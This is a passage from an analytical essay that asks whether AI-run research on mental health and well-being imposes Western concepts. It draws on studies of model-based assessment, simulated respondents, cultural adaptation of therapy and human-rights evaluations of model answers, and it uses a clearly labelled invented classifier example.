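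The scores correlated at 0.42 on average with people's own answers to a daily questionnaire, about as closely as ratings by friends, relatives and clinicians usually match people's views of themselves. For negative emotion, the scores correlated at 0.54 with ratings from clinical interviews. For antagonism and anankastia, neither the scores nor people's own answers matched the interviews.

These are good results for a minute of talk a day, and they show that the models, the questionnaire and the interviewers often detected the same things. But all three used the same five categories, and the interviews followed the DSM, so the results cannot show that these were the right things to look for in another culture. For instance, the models' anankastia scores reflected emotional constraint, avoidance of risk and rigid morality. In a community that admires restraint and strict morals, someone might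 score high because they were brought up to follow those norms.

Ringwald and colleagues write that they were "unable to test bias across demographic and cultural groups", and warn that models could treat culturally normal behavior as pathological or miss symptoms particular to a culture. But the warning comes near the end of the paper. The abstract concludes that language models can assess most major forms of psychopathology "from mere minutes of audio", without mentioning language or culture. The researchers also suggest using the method on large databases such as UK Biobank. Anyone who later used the resulting scores would see a number for each person and might never read the warning.

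### GPT-5.4 chooses between lives

Models can also stand in for participants as simulated respondents. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, tested how well OpenAI's GPT-5.4 does this. They used 28 short life stories, each covering topics such as work, family, friendships and death, and they varied details such as income and age at death. They showed pairs of stories to Americans and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs. The main analysis covers 2,907 people, weighted to resemble the US adult population.

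Two Americans shown the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. The correlation between GPT-5.4's choice and a person's was 0.33, or 0.36 if the model reasoned first. The model therefore predicted an American's choice better than another American's choice did. One reason is that people are inconsistent. Shown the same pair again four weeks later, they chose the same life only 74% of the time. After allowing for such inconsistency, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model's choice matched the majority's real preference in about 86% of pairs, or 92% with reasoning.

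A model that always chose the majority's answer would still misrepresent many people. The researchers estimate that on average 20% of Americans actually prefer the less popular life. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer more than nine times in ten when they repeated a question, so asking it a thousand times would not reproduce that minority's answers. Giving it each respondent's age, family and attitudes did not meaningfully help.

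The model also did not always make the same trade-offs as people. When it reasoned before answering, it valued a longer life, relative to income, at more than twice what the Americans did. Without reasoning, its valuation was close enough to theirs that the difference could be due to chance. Economists use such valuations to judge whether a lower speed limit is justified, so whether the model is set to reason first could affect the advice a government receives. The question also assumes a particular conception of well-being, in which the better life is the one a person would choose for themselves.

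The paper says that the method may work for some populations and not others, and its abstract mentions Americans. But the abstract ends by recommending the method for studying "human preferences". The conclusion suggests using it for people whom researchers cannot survey but who left written traces, including "non-internet-connected communities". The study provides no evidence that this would work, and such communities have contributed very little to the text that models learn from. The researchers tell the model to act as a member of the population being studied, so the study also doesn't show which lives GPT-5.4 would favor by default.

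Simulations can also produce effects that people don't show. *AI4Research* (2025), a survey of AI in science, describes a test in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects from 154 classic experiments but also gave unexpected significant results at a rate of 71.6%. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) cites a finding that simulated survey answers exaggerate hostility between political opponents. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), agents built on the same model can behave in qualitatively different ways depending on how researchers specify them. A researcher who simulates Malagasy migrants therefore has to decide what a Malagasy migrant is like when writing the prompt.

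*LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) presents S-Researcher, a system that takes a study from design to written report using only simulated participants, although human researchers can step in at each stage. A simulated participant might just choose a number when asked about stomach pain, whereas some real participants in Yangon revealed that the question made them think of spicy food.

### Literature reviews and policy papers

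A model that summarizes earlier research has to group related studies. If it labels both Cantril's ladder scores and life satisfaction scores "well-being", readers cannot see why a country such as Egypt scores low in one study and high in another. It may also replace "American students" with "people", which removes the only clue to where a result came from.

Some policy research already runs without human researchers. *HLER* (2026) describes the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich, in which AI agents choose questions, find public data, write the analysis code and draft whole papers. Language models then judge these papers against human-written research in a tournament. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* counts 651 papers by the project's agents.

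A paper that evaluates a policy needs a measure of success. Income, life satisfaction and the number of depression diagnoses are all possible measures, and a policy could improve one while worsening another. A human referee might question the choice of income. Such a challenge may be less likely when similar language models write and review the paper, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### An invented classifier with 99.4% accuracy

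In this invented example, the ministry wants to know how many people in a district need help. Of 1,000 adults, 200 have disabling distress, which keeps them from working or looking after their families. Of those, 120 meet DSM criteria for a disorder. The other 80 don't, perhaps because the DSM doesn't list their symptoms. A classifier, a program that sorts people into categories, flags 114 of the 120 and nobody else.

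Its accuracy is the share of people it sorts correctly. Against DSM labels, it is right about the 114 people it flags and the 880 it correctly passes over:

(114 + 880) / 1,000 = 99.4%

| | Judged by DSM criteria | Judged by disabling distress |
|---|---|---|
| People who count as cases | 120 | 200 |
| Cases the classifier finds | 114 (95%) | 114 (57%) |
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 91.4% |
| Actual prevalence | 12% | 20% |
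| Prevalence the classifier reports | 11.4% | 11.4% |

The classifier misses 86 people with disabling distress, six by mistake and 80 because they are labeled healthy. Even a perfect DSM classifier would find only 60% of the people with disabling distress.

Collecting more data with DSM labels would not reveal this. In a sample of 10,000 people like these, 800 would have disabling distress but be labeled "no disorder", and the classifier's failure to flag them would count as 800 correct predictions. The larger sample would only make the 99.4% figure more precise. If a rival classifier flagged the same 114 people and also the 80 distressed people labeled "no disorder", its accuracy against DSM labels would be 91.4%, because those 80 would count as false alarms. The developers would therefore reject it, even though it found more of the people who need help.

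The evidence has to come from sources other than the DSM labels. Researchers could randomly select 100 of the 886 people the classifier did not flag and ask each, in an open conversation, how they are and what they can no longer do. About ten would have disabling distress, but DSM interviews with the same 100 would probably find one case or none. Relatives and local healers could name people they worry about, and a follow-up a year later could show who had lost work, attempted suicide or recovered.

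Such evidence would reveal the gap without settling whether all 80 are ill. Some may be mourning in ways their community expects, which doesn't count as a disorder under the DSM, and others may need food or debt relief more than treatment. The broader standard rests on a value judgment too, because someone has to decide how much distress is disabling. The ministry could truthfully report that about 11% of adults meet DSM criteria according to its classifier, but not that 11% are in serious distress.

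### Inductive risk

Values also enter science in another, better-known way, by affecting how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis. Any decision to accept one may be mistaken, a risk philosophers call inductive risk. Richard Rudner in the 1950s, and Heather Douglas more recently, argued that the evidence required should depend on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. In Alexandrova's example, a relatively small amount of evidence may be enough to accept that a drug causes heart attacks, because the harm would be so serious.

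The six people whom the classifier missed by mistake raise this kind of question. A classifier usually gives each person a score and flags those above a cutoff. With a lower cutoff, the ministry might find some of the six but would also send some healthy people for interviews. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to leave a depressed person untreated than to interview a healthy person unnecessarily.

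Even if the ministry knew for certain who met DSM criteria, and so faced no inductive risk in that judgment, it would still have to decide whether the other 80 counted. Alexandrova likewise argues that mixed claims in general would still depend on values even if scientists kept moral considerations out of every decision about evidence.

A margin of error accounts for chance in who was sampled, but not for the choice of standard. With 1,000 people, the usual 95% interval around 11.4% runs from about 9.4% to 13.4%, and 20% lies far outside it.

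### The argument that AI would universalize silently

Put as an argument, the worry about AI-run research has six premises:

1. Any study of well-being or mental disorder applies a standard that rests on value judgments.
2. When researchers name no standard, the model they use supplies its default.
3. That default leans toward the concepts of WEIRD populations.
4. Researchers usually check the model's output against data that rest on the same concepts.
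5. The value judgment is missing from the published report, or from the parts that most people read.
6. Researchers everywhere use similar models, so their studies will rarely disagree in ways that expose the default.

If all six are true, AI-run research will tend to present one culture's concepts as findings about everyone, and few people will notice.

It is well established that judgments about well-being depend on values. Boorse would deny this for disorder, because he regards dysfunction as a purely factual matter. When researchers don't specify a standard, the model supplies a default almost by definition. They can avoid relying on that default by naming a standard, provided the model applies it faithfully.

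There is good evidence that language models have a WEIRD lean in moral and social values, but much less evidence of one for mental disorder. Sakai and colleagues, for instance, found no clear lean in the depressive symptoms models chose when the prompt gave no nationality.

The video diary study fits the premise about checking, because the models and the interviewers shared the same categories. The NBER study fits it only in part, because it compared the model with new answers from people, which could have proved the model wrong. But all those people lived in the United States.

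Both papers state their limits, but their broader claims about psychopathology and human preferences go beyond them. The claim that similar models will produce matching studies is still largely a prediction. Gao and Xiao's agents differed on measures even when they ran on two models from the same company.

The risk is therefore plausible, and there is evidence for several parts of the argument, but nobody appears to have traced a false universal claim in a published study back to a model's default.

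### Whether human research is any better

One could reply that human researchers have treated one culture's concepts as universal for decades. Most samples in leading psychology journals came from the United States long before chatbots existed. Alexandrova notes that researchers often choose measures of well-being because they are easy to use, have good statistical properties or are customary in the field. Ringwald and colleagues note that clinical interviews have the same cultural limits as their models.

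All of this is true, so older research can't be treated as a neutral baseline. But AI could still make the problem worse. In studies run by people, a translator can object that a question is absurd, or an interviewer can notice that everyone misunderstands it. An AI system that translates the questions, scores the answers and writes the report may remove several of these people at once.

### Whether models' knowledge solves the problem

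Models are also trained on a great deal of cross-cultural research. A current model can probably explain *kufungisisa* or the category fallacy if asked, which many doctoral students could not. Defenders of AI-run research can fairly argue that a well-informed assistant should make psychology less parochial.

But a model may be able to state a fact without using it. Models that were told each person's country still predicted about the same life satisfaction for Mexicans as for similar Americans, and instructions to think about culture did not reliably improve models' choice of symptoms. Those were older and mostly small models, and current ones may do better. Even so, someone has to ask them to consider culture, and a researcher who assumes that depression means the same thing everywhere has no reason to do that.

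### Universal and imported categories

Applying a category everywhere is not a mistake if the category is universal. Low mood, fatigue and loss of interest occur in very different places, which gives the universalist case some support. A universalist could say that the 120 people in the invented district who meet DSM criteria would be ill anywhere.

This reply may be right, but it would not tell the ministry what to do about the other 80. A disorder can have a universal core even if the official symptom list leaves out a symptom that matters locally or sets the threshold in the wrong place. DSM-labelled data cannot show which parts of the list are universal. The reply is also weaker for well-being, because people in different countries disagree even about how much happiness is ideal.

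Some people want the imported category, as many Chinese psychiatrists did when depression replaced neurasthenia. A woman in Madagascar might prefer a diagnosis of depression to *alahelo maré*, "deep sadness", if it brought her treatment. Researchers who withheld that diagnosis in the name of local culture would also be imposing a choice on her.

But people can choose a category only if they know there are others. The Chinese psychiatrists knew both diagnoses and argued about them. A ministry that receives the figure of 11.4%, with no sign that another standard would give 20%, has not made a choice. Even when a ministry does choose, patients may want something different.

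### Scale, uniformity and apparent neutrality

AI makes research very cheap. The human study that Gao and Xiao took as their model used the equivalent of 27 years of one person's work, while their 150 agents finished in about 25 hours for $1,558. Miao and colleagues put the cost of one analysis at about $1.68. A popular model with a narrow idea of well-being could affect thousands of papers before anyone objected, whereas a laboratory with the same idea affects its own papers and perhaps those of its students. The low cost also makes it affordable to repeat a study using a different conception of well-being.

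Uniformity could do more damage, because scientists treat agreement between separate studies as a sign of truth. Gao and Xiao also gave their task to 35 agents running on OpenAI's models, and 34 of them measured trading volume in shares, compared with only 60 of the 150 Claude agents. The middle half of the results spanned 10.7 percentage points a year among the Claude agents and 1.7 among the OpenAI agents. The OpenAI agents agreed more because nearly all of them had made the same choice; their data were no better. Similarly, if a hundred AI-run studies all equated well-being with life satisfaction, their agreement could look like replication.

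Scores from a model may also seem culturally neutral. Readers can guess whose concepts a questionnaire uses if they see that it follows the American Psychiatric Association's manual, but they can't guess this from a statement that a language model scored the transcripts. An average over six models looks like the judgment of an independent panel, though the six learned from much of the same kind of text. None of these studies measured whether readers trust such scores more than a psychiatrist's, so this is the least tested of the ways AI might make the problem worse.

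Ringwald and colleagues suggest that models could eventually be less biased than human interviewers, because researchers can apply the same correction to every transcript. However, if that correction is mistaken, the error will also affect every transcript.

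## Ways to expose or change the default

People must notice that a finding depends on a model's default before they can correct the default. The easiest remedies therefore change how researchers report their results, without changing the model.

### Putting the standard in an "if"

Nagel's method of restating findings as conditionals starts from two ways of using a word such as "well-being". In Alexandrova's terms, scientists appraise when they endorse a standard of well-being and judge people's lives by it. They estimate when they report how far people's lives have the features a standard lists, without endorsing it. In Nagel's own example, a doctor can estimate from a blood count that a patient is anemic without appraising anemia as bad.

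Stating the standard of well-being in an "if" clause turns an appraisal into an estimate of what follows under that standard. The psychologist Gruber and her colleagues claimed that happiness is not always good for well-being. Alexandrova's conditional version is that if well-being means functioning well in many areas over a whole life, happiness can interfere with it. Even someone who thinks that well-being is happiness could accept the conditional version.

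Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose which "if" to study. She considers three ways to choose without asking scientists to judge values:

- Scientists could use the standard of the community they study. But people within one community disagree, and any way of settling their disagreement rests on a value judgment.
- They could study every standard. But there are too many, and narrowing them down takes a value judgment.
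- They could leave the choice to philosophers or elected officials. But value questions keep arising during the research, as when researchers who see divorce as a chance for growth decide to follow people for years.

AI agents can repeat an analysis under another standard with little effort, but they still need data relevant to that standard. For example, they can't use a survey with no questions about God to find out whether city life brings people closer to God.

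In *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, Holroyd argues that scientists should write conditionals, though he accepts that choosing what follows the "if" keeps values in science. He imagines an economist who finds that people's lifetime savings are strongly correlated with the class they say they belong to. A colleague who defines class by occupation might cite this result, though it may not hold under his definition. Writing "if class is the one people say they belong to, it is strongly correlated with lifetime savings" would warn him of this and also suggest a follow-up study. The economist could still use her knowledge about values to defend her definition elsewhere in the article.

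Holroyd also answers the philosopher Ludwig's objection that definitions contain contested words that need defining in turn. He replies that stating the main assumptions is worthwhile even if others remain unstated, just as laws against theft are worthwhile though they don't stop every burglary. That seems right for a headline finding, since readers need to know that "mental health" meant a score on the PHQ-8, but not the history of each of its eight questions.

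A conditional costs only a few words, but it remains a better remedy for inattention than for imposition.

### Three rules for an AI-written study

Alexandrova's own rules require more than qualifying a claim with an "if". Suppose again that Madagascar's health ministry asks an AI system to study whether moving to the city harms mental health.

Alexandrova's first rule is to find the value judgments in a study's methods and measures. Sometimes one sentence in the methods section reveals them, but they are harder to find when a measure has no theory behind it. Her example is an index of child well-being that combines infant mortality, vaccination, school attendance and a few other statistics. Its users don't believe that these things constitute child well-being, but they usually don't say what does. A distress score from a language model has the same problem if the prompt didn't define distress.

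For the ministry's study, the researchers would publish the prompts, the translation they chose for "unmotivated" and the rule for excluding bereaved people. They could also ask the agent to list its own value judgments. This takes almost no effort, but the agent may leave out the very judgments it made by default, so a person should also read the code and transcripts. Alexandrova also wants researchers to acknowledge the alternatives and admit that choosing among them depends partly on values, not just convenience.

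The second rule is to check whether the result holds when people disagree about values. The agent could use three measures to compare movers with people who stayed: their PHQ-8 scores, the three syndromes that residents of the southwest describe, and whether they can still work. If the movers did worse on all three, the ministry could act without deciding which measure was right. Alexandrova hopes that good measures of child well-being are robust in this way, but only across the theories that people hold in the contemporary West. In Madagascar, a result would also have to hold across Malagasy disagreements. If one model scored all three measures from the same interviews, their agreement might reflect the model's biases more than how people were doing.

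With invented results, the finding might change like this:

- Before: "Moving to the city harms mental health."
- After: "If mental health means having few DSM symptoms of depression, moving to the city harms it; if it means being free of the syndromes that residents describe, we found no effect."

The second version is a problem for a ministry that wanted a single answer. Alexandrova's third rule, to consult the relevant parties, is meant for such cases. Her example is the British statistics office, which between 2010 and 2012 published possible measures of national well-being and asked the public whether anything was missing. The final set included people's own ratings of their happiness, life satisfaction and sense of meaning, as well as life expectancy and educational achievement.

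Alexandrova goes further and proposes groups that hear the case for each standard, discuss it with a moderator and try to agree. The groups would include scholars of well-being, the researchers, the officials who will use the results and a representative sample of the people affected. She concedes that such exercises are expensive, hard to organize and may not succeed, but thinks it would be wrong not to try.

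If a ministry consulted simulated respondents to save money, it would defeat the purpose of consultation, because it would be using the model to check the model's own default. The simulation would also tend to leave out dissenters, whom a consultation most needs to hear. Of the three rules, only consultation deals directly with imposition, and even then a majority can outvote people with good reasons to disagree.

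### Asking before naming a disorder

A clinician or a chatbot can consult the person concerned directly. The DSM-5's tool for this is the Cultural Formulation Interview, which Ioannou and colleagues used with their three patients in Gothenburg. Its 16 questions cover four domains:

- how the person defines the problem;
- what they think caused it, who supports them, and how their background and identity bear on it;
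- how they have coped and what help they have sought before;
- what affects the help they seek now.

*Efficacy pilot study of the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interview*, from a Norwegian hospital unit for adolescents, describes a version of the interview for people close to the patient and 12 additional modules for particular groups and situations. The interview is meant for every patient, not only for minorities.

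*A Hispanic Female Presenting With the Cultural Syndrome "El Salto"* (Barcelo, Blair and colleagues, 2025) describes using the Cultural Formulation Interview with an 87-year-old Cuban American woman who had felt low since learning three months earlier that she had Parkinson's disease. Since her teens, she had also felt a *salto*, a "jump" or churning in her abdomen, when she was worried. Asked about causes in Question 4, she connected the feeling with worries about her family. Question 9 asks whether anything in the person's background or identity affects the problem, and she answered that people in her community often speak of a *salto* when the body reacts to stress. She considered it normal and had not come because of it.

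The psychiatrists still diagnosed generalized anxiety disorder and major depression under the DSM-5, and she agreed to take two antidepressants. The diagnoses may well have been right, since she had struggled to control her worries for nine years and had stopped knitting and phoning her friends. But the interview changed how the psychiatrists understood the *salto* more than it changed which diagnoses they chose. Eliciting a patient's account reduces inattention because the clinician notices that it differs from their own, but it reduces imposition only if the account can change the conclusion.

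Before naming a disorder, a model that followed this approach would have to find out:

- what the person calls the problem, and how they would describe it to a friend;
- what they and the people around them think caused it;
- whether their community would consider the reaction normal in the circumstances;
- what it stops them from doing;
- what kind of help they want.

Even the DSM's definition of mental disorder requires asking whether a reaction is normal. The model should stop going through the list if there are signs of immediate danger.

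The interview can be hard to fit into a busy clinic. According to *EPA guidance on cultural competence training*, from the European Psychiatric Association, it takes about 20 minutes, and learning to use it takes about an hour. Parnassia, the largest provider of mental health services in the Netherlands, made it part of every first assessment in 2017. *Symptom vs context* (Silvius, Antezana and Ghane, 2024) reports that clinicians used it in only 13.2% of these assessments. Of 150 clinicians who answered a survey, 6.9% thought it clearly added something, 48% saw little or no added value, and 60% thought it useful only with ethnic minority patients. One said it "feels like a checklist to me". Only a fifth of those invited took part, so these views may not be typical, and many had never received the optional training.

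A model has more time than a clinician and would not skip the questions to save effort. But it could easily turn them into a checklist too, by asking all 16 and then making the same diagnosis it would have made without them.

No published study appears to have tested a model conducting the Cultural Formulation Interview. *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, testing a system of two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. One agent interviews a person in Persian, keeping private notes and consulting the ICD-11 diagnostic classification. The other reads the transcript and proposes up to three diagnoses, or none.

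The team analyzed interviews with 101 adult volunteers in Iran, 49 conducted by the system and 52 by the same model with a simpler prompt. Two psychologists then read each transcript and decided whether it supported any diagnosis. The system agreed with them in 79.6% of its cases, compared with 65.4% for the simpler version. Both versions also read all 101 transcripts. Of the 58 in which the psychologists found no support for a diagnosis, the system withheld a diagnosis in 39 and the simpler version in 27.

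A model that can decline to diagnose is less likely to diagnose a widow's mourning as an illness. However, the psychologists saw only what the model had asked about, so they could have missed the same things. They also rated the system's diagnostic questioning slightly below the simpler version's (3.53 versus 3.68 out of 5). Both the psychologists and the system used the ICD-11, so their agreement does not show that its categories suited the people interviewed.

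### Adapting a treatment

Models can also adapt existing treatments for people from another culture. *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques* (Demetry, Carlbring and Andersson, 2026) compares how a model and a Syrian-born psychologist living in Sweden each translated two Swedish texts into Arabic and adapted them. Both followed nearly the same instructions. The texts came from cognitive behavioral therapy, which tries to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. One taught people to face what makes them anxious, and the other taught them to identify their automatic thoughts.

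The raters were 128 Arabic-speaking immigrants, refugees and children of immigrants, mostly in Sweden, Denmark and Germany. Each read two texts without knowing who or what had written them, and scored them for cultural relevance (from 5 to 25) and acceptability (from 1 to 5). These are the averages over both techniques:

| | AI | Psychologist |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural relevance, first text read | 18.5 | 16.4 |
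| Cultural relevance, second text read | 18.2 | 17.9 |
| Acceptability, first text read | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Acceptability, second text read | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that the AI did about as well as this one psychologist, who needed four and a half hours. That result is useful for a clinic that cannot afford an expert. But the raters were not patients, and nobody tested whether either version made anyone feel better. About three-quarters of the raters had university degrees, so their approval is weak evidence that the texts would suit Arabic speakers with less schooling.

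Adaptation reduces imposition when it replaces examples and ideas that would be foreign to readers. The instructions covered the treatment's goals and concepts as well as its language. But every version taught the same two techniques, and raters could not choose a different kind of help. Adaptation does not address inattention unless the clinic tells readers what it left unchanged.

Instructions to consider culture can also improve a chatbot's replies, though not reliably. *Cultural Prompting Improves the Empathy and Cultural Responsiveness of GPT-Generated Therapy Responses* (Xie, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) reports this improvement in replies to Chinese American family caregivers. But Demetry and colleagues cite an evaluation in which ChatGPT, told to act as a multicultural therapist, drifted back to advice that ignored the user's culture. Earlier tests also had mixed results. Changing the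 language, persona or community label sometimes made models' judgments worse, and adding one sentence about Africa also altered predictions for Latin America.

### Changing what the model learns

Developers could instead change the default itself, starting with the training text. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* gives some indication of what more varied text can do. It ranked countries by how closely their people's answers to the World Values Survey matched a model's, and compared this ranking with a measure of each WEIRD trait, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. The score for being Western was 0.28 for GPT-3.5 and 0.11 for BLOOM, whose training text covers 46 languages. The score for being rich was 0.17 for GPT-3.5 and 0.15 for BLOOM. If training text explains the difference, more languages reduce a Western lean but do little about an affluent one, perhaps because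 the people who write online tend to be better off in every language.

Further training on a smaller regional dataset costs much less than building a new model. *An Ubuntu-guided large language model framework for cognitive behavioral mental health dialogue* describes a GPT model that researchers trained further to offer therapy in keeping with Ubuntu, a southern African ethic in which people become fully human through others. Psychologists from two South African universities reviewed the work. The evaluation used simulated cases and assessed how natural and coherent the conversations were, whether the model applied standard therapy techniques, and whether its language suited the culture. This evaluation could show that a model can learn a local manner of speaking, but not whether its intended users would want its advice.

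Local raters could change which answers a model learns to prefer. But if raters in Antananarivo taught it to send bereaved women to their aunts, that advice would become the new default, given to women in Stockholm too, unless the model also learned when to give it. Developers would also have to recruit raters in many places, including people without university degrees, and repeat the work as attitudes changed.

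Researchers could avoid choosing a single standard by training a model on several. In the invented district, they could label each interview twice, once by DSM criteria and once by disabling distress, and train a classifier to give both answers. The ministry would then receive two figures and would be unlikely to overlook that it had a choice. Labelling would take about twice the work. This approach would do less to impose outside standards on the people of the district only if they helped decide what counts as disabling.

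### Cultural variety and human rights

A model that learns a community's ideas about distress may also learn its ideas about women. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* tried to measure this danger. Three language models judged whether five models' answers to the World Values Survey violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three judges said so. The researchers checked 150 of these judgments by hand, and 91% were correct. The table shows the share of each model's answers that counted as violations, with the models in order of how closely they matched Western countries:

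| Model | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Less WEIRD models such as BLOOM and Qwen were 2 to 4 percentage points more likely than GPT-4 to violate human rights. The paper's summary gives this gap as 2% to 4%, but it holds only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was the most Western of the five models, yet it did about as badly as Qwen on the Universal Declaration and worse than BLOOM on all three regional charters. GPT-4 may have done best because of better safety training, regardless of its cultural leanings. The results don't establish that a model must respect rights less as it becomes less Western.

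Some of the answers are still disturbing. Llama-3 and BLOOM agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man, and BLOOM and GPT-3.5 agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. Other violations are doubtful, because a model can report an abuse without approving of it. For example, GPT-4 and BLOOM said that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections, and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights.

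A relativist would say that the study assumes what it should prove. It treats a list of rights as the correct standard and faults models that depart from it, just as psychologists treated Western ideas of happiness as universal. Most of Africa was still under colonial rule when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, so a relativist would see training a model to follow it as another imposition.

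A defender of rights would answer that the regional charters come from Asian, Arab and African governments, and that GPT-4 had the fewest violations under all of them. She would also object to the relativist that a model that adopted the majority view of wife-beating in Tajikistan would be imposing it on the wives. In the World Values Survey, only 23% of people there said that it is never justified for a man to beat his wife, compared with 91% in New Zealand.

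The defender of rights has the better argument here, even by Alexandrova's definition of imposition, because a beaten wife has a good reason to reject her neighbors' standard. But the two sides conflict in fewer cases than the debate suggests. No charter specifies how happy a person should want to be or whether a headache can be a sign of grief. Without endangering anyone's rights, a model could learn that people in southwestern Madagascar often see overeating as a sign of health, or that a *salto* is an ordinary part of worry. The hard cases are those where a local idea of a good life gives some people authority over others. If a woman says that she is miserable because her husband tracks her movements, a model should not tell her that this is what marriage is like where she lives.

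*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* suggests training models on written principles that include human rights, with input from the public, but does not test this. Such principles would give a model a different default. Publishing them would at least draw attention to that default, because users could read the standard and object to it. Whether the principles also avoided imposing some people's views on others would depend on who wrote them, and a company would have to pay for real consultation in many countries to learn what people there accept.
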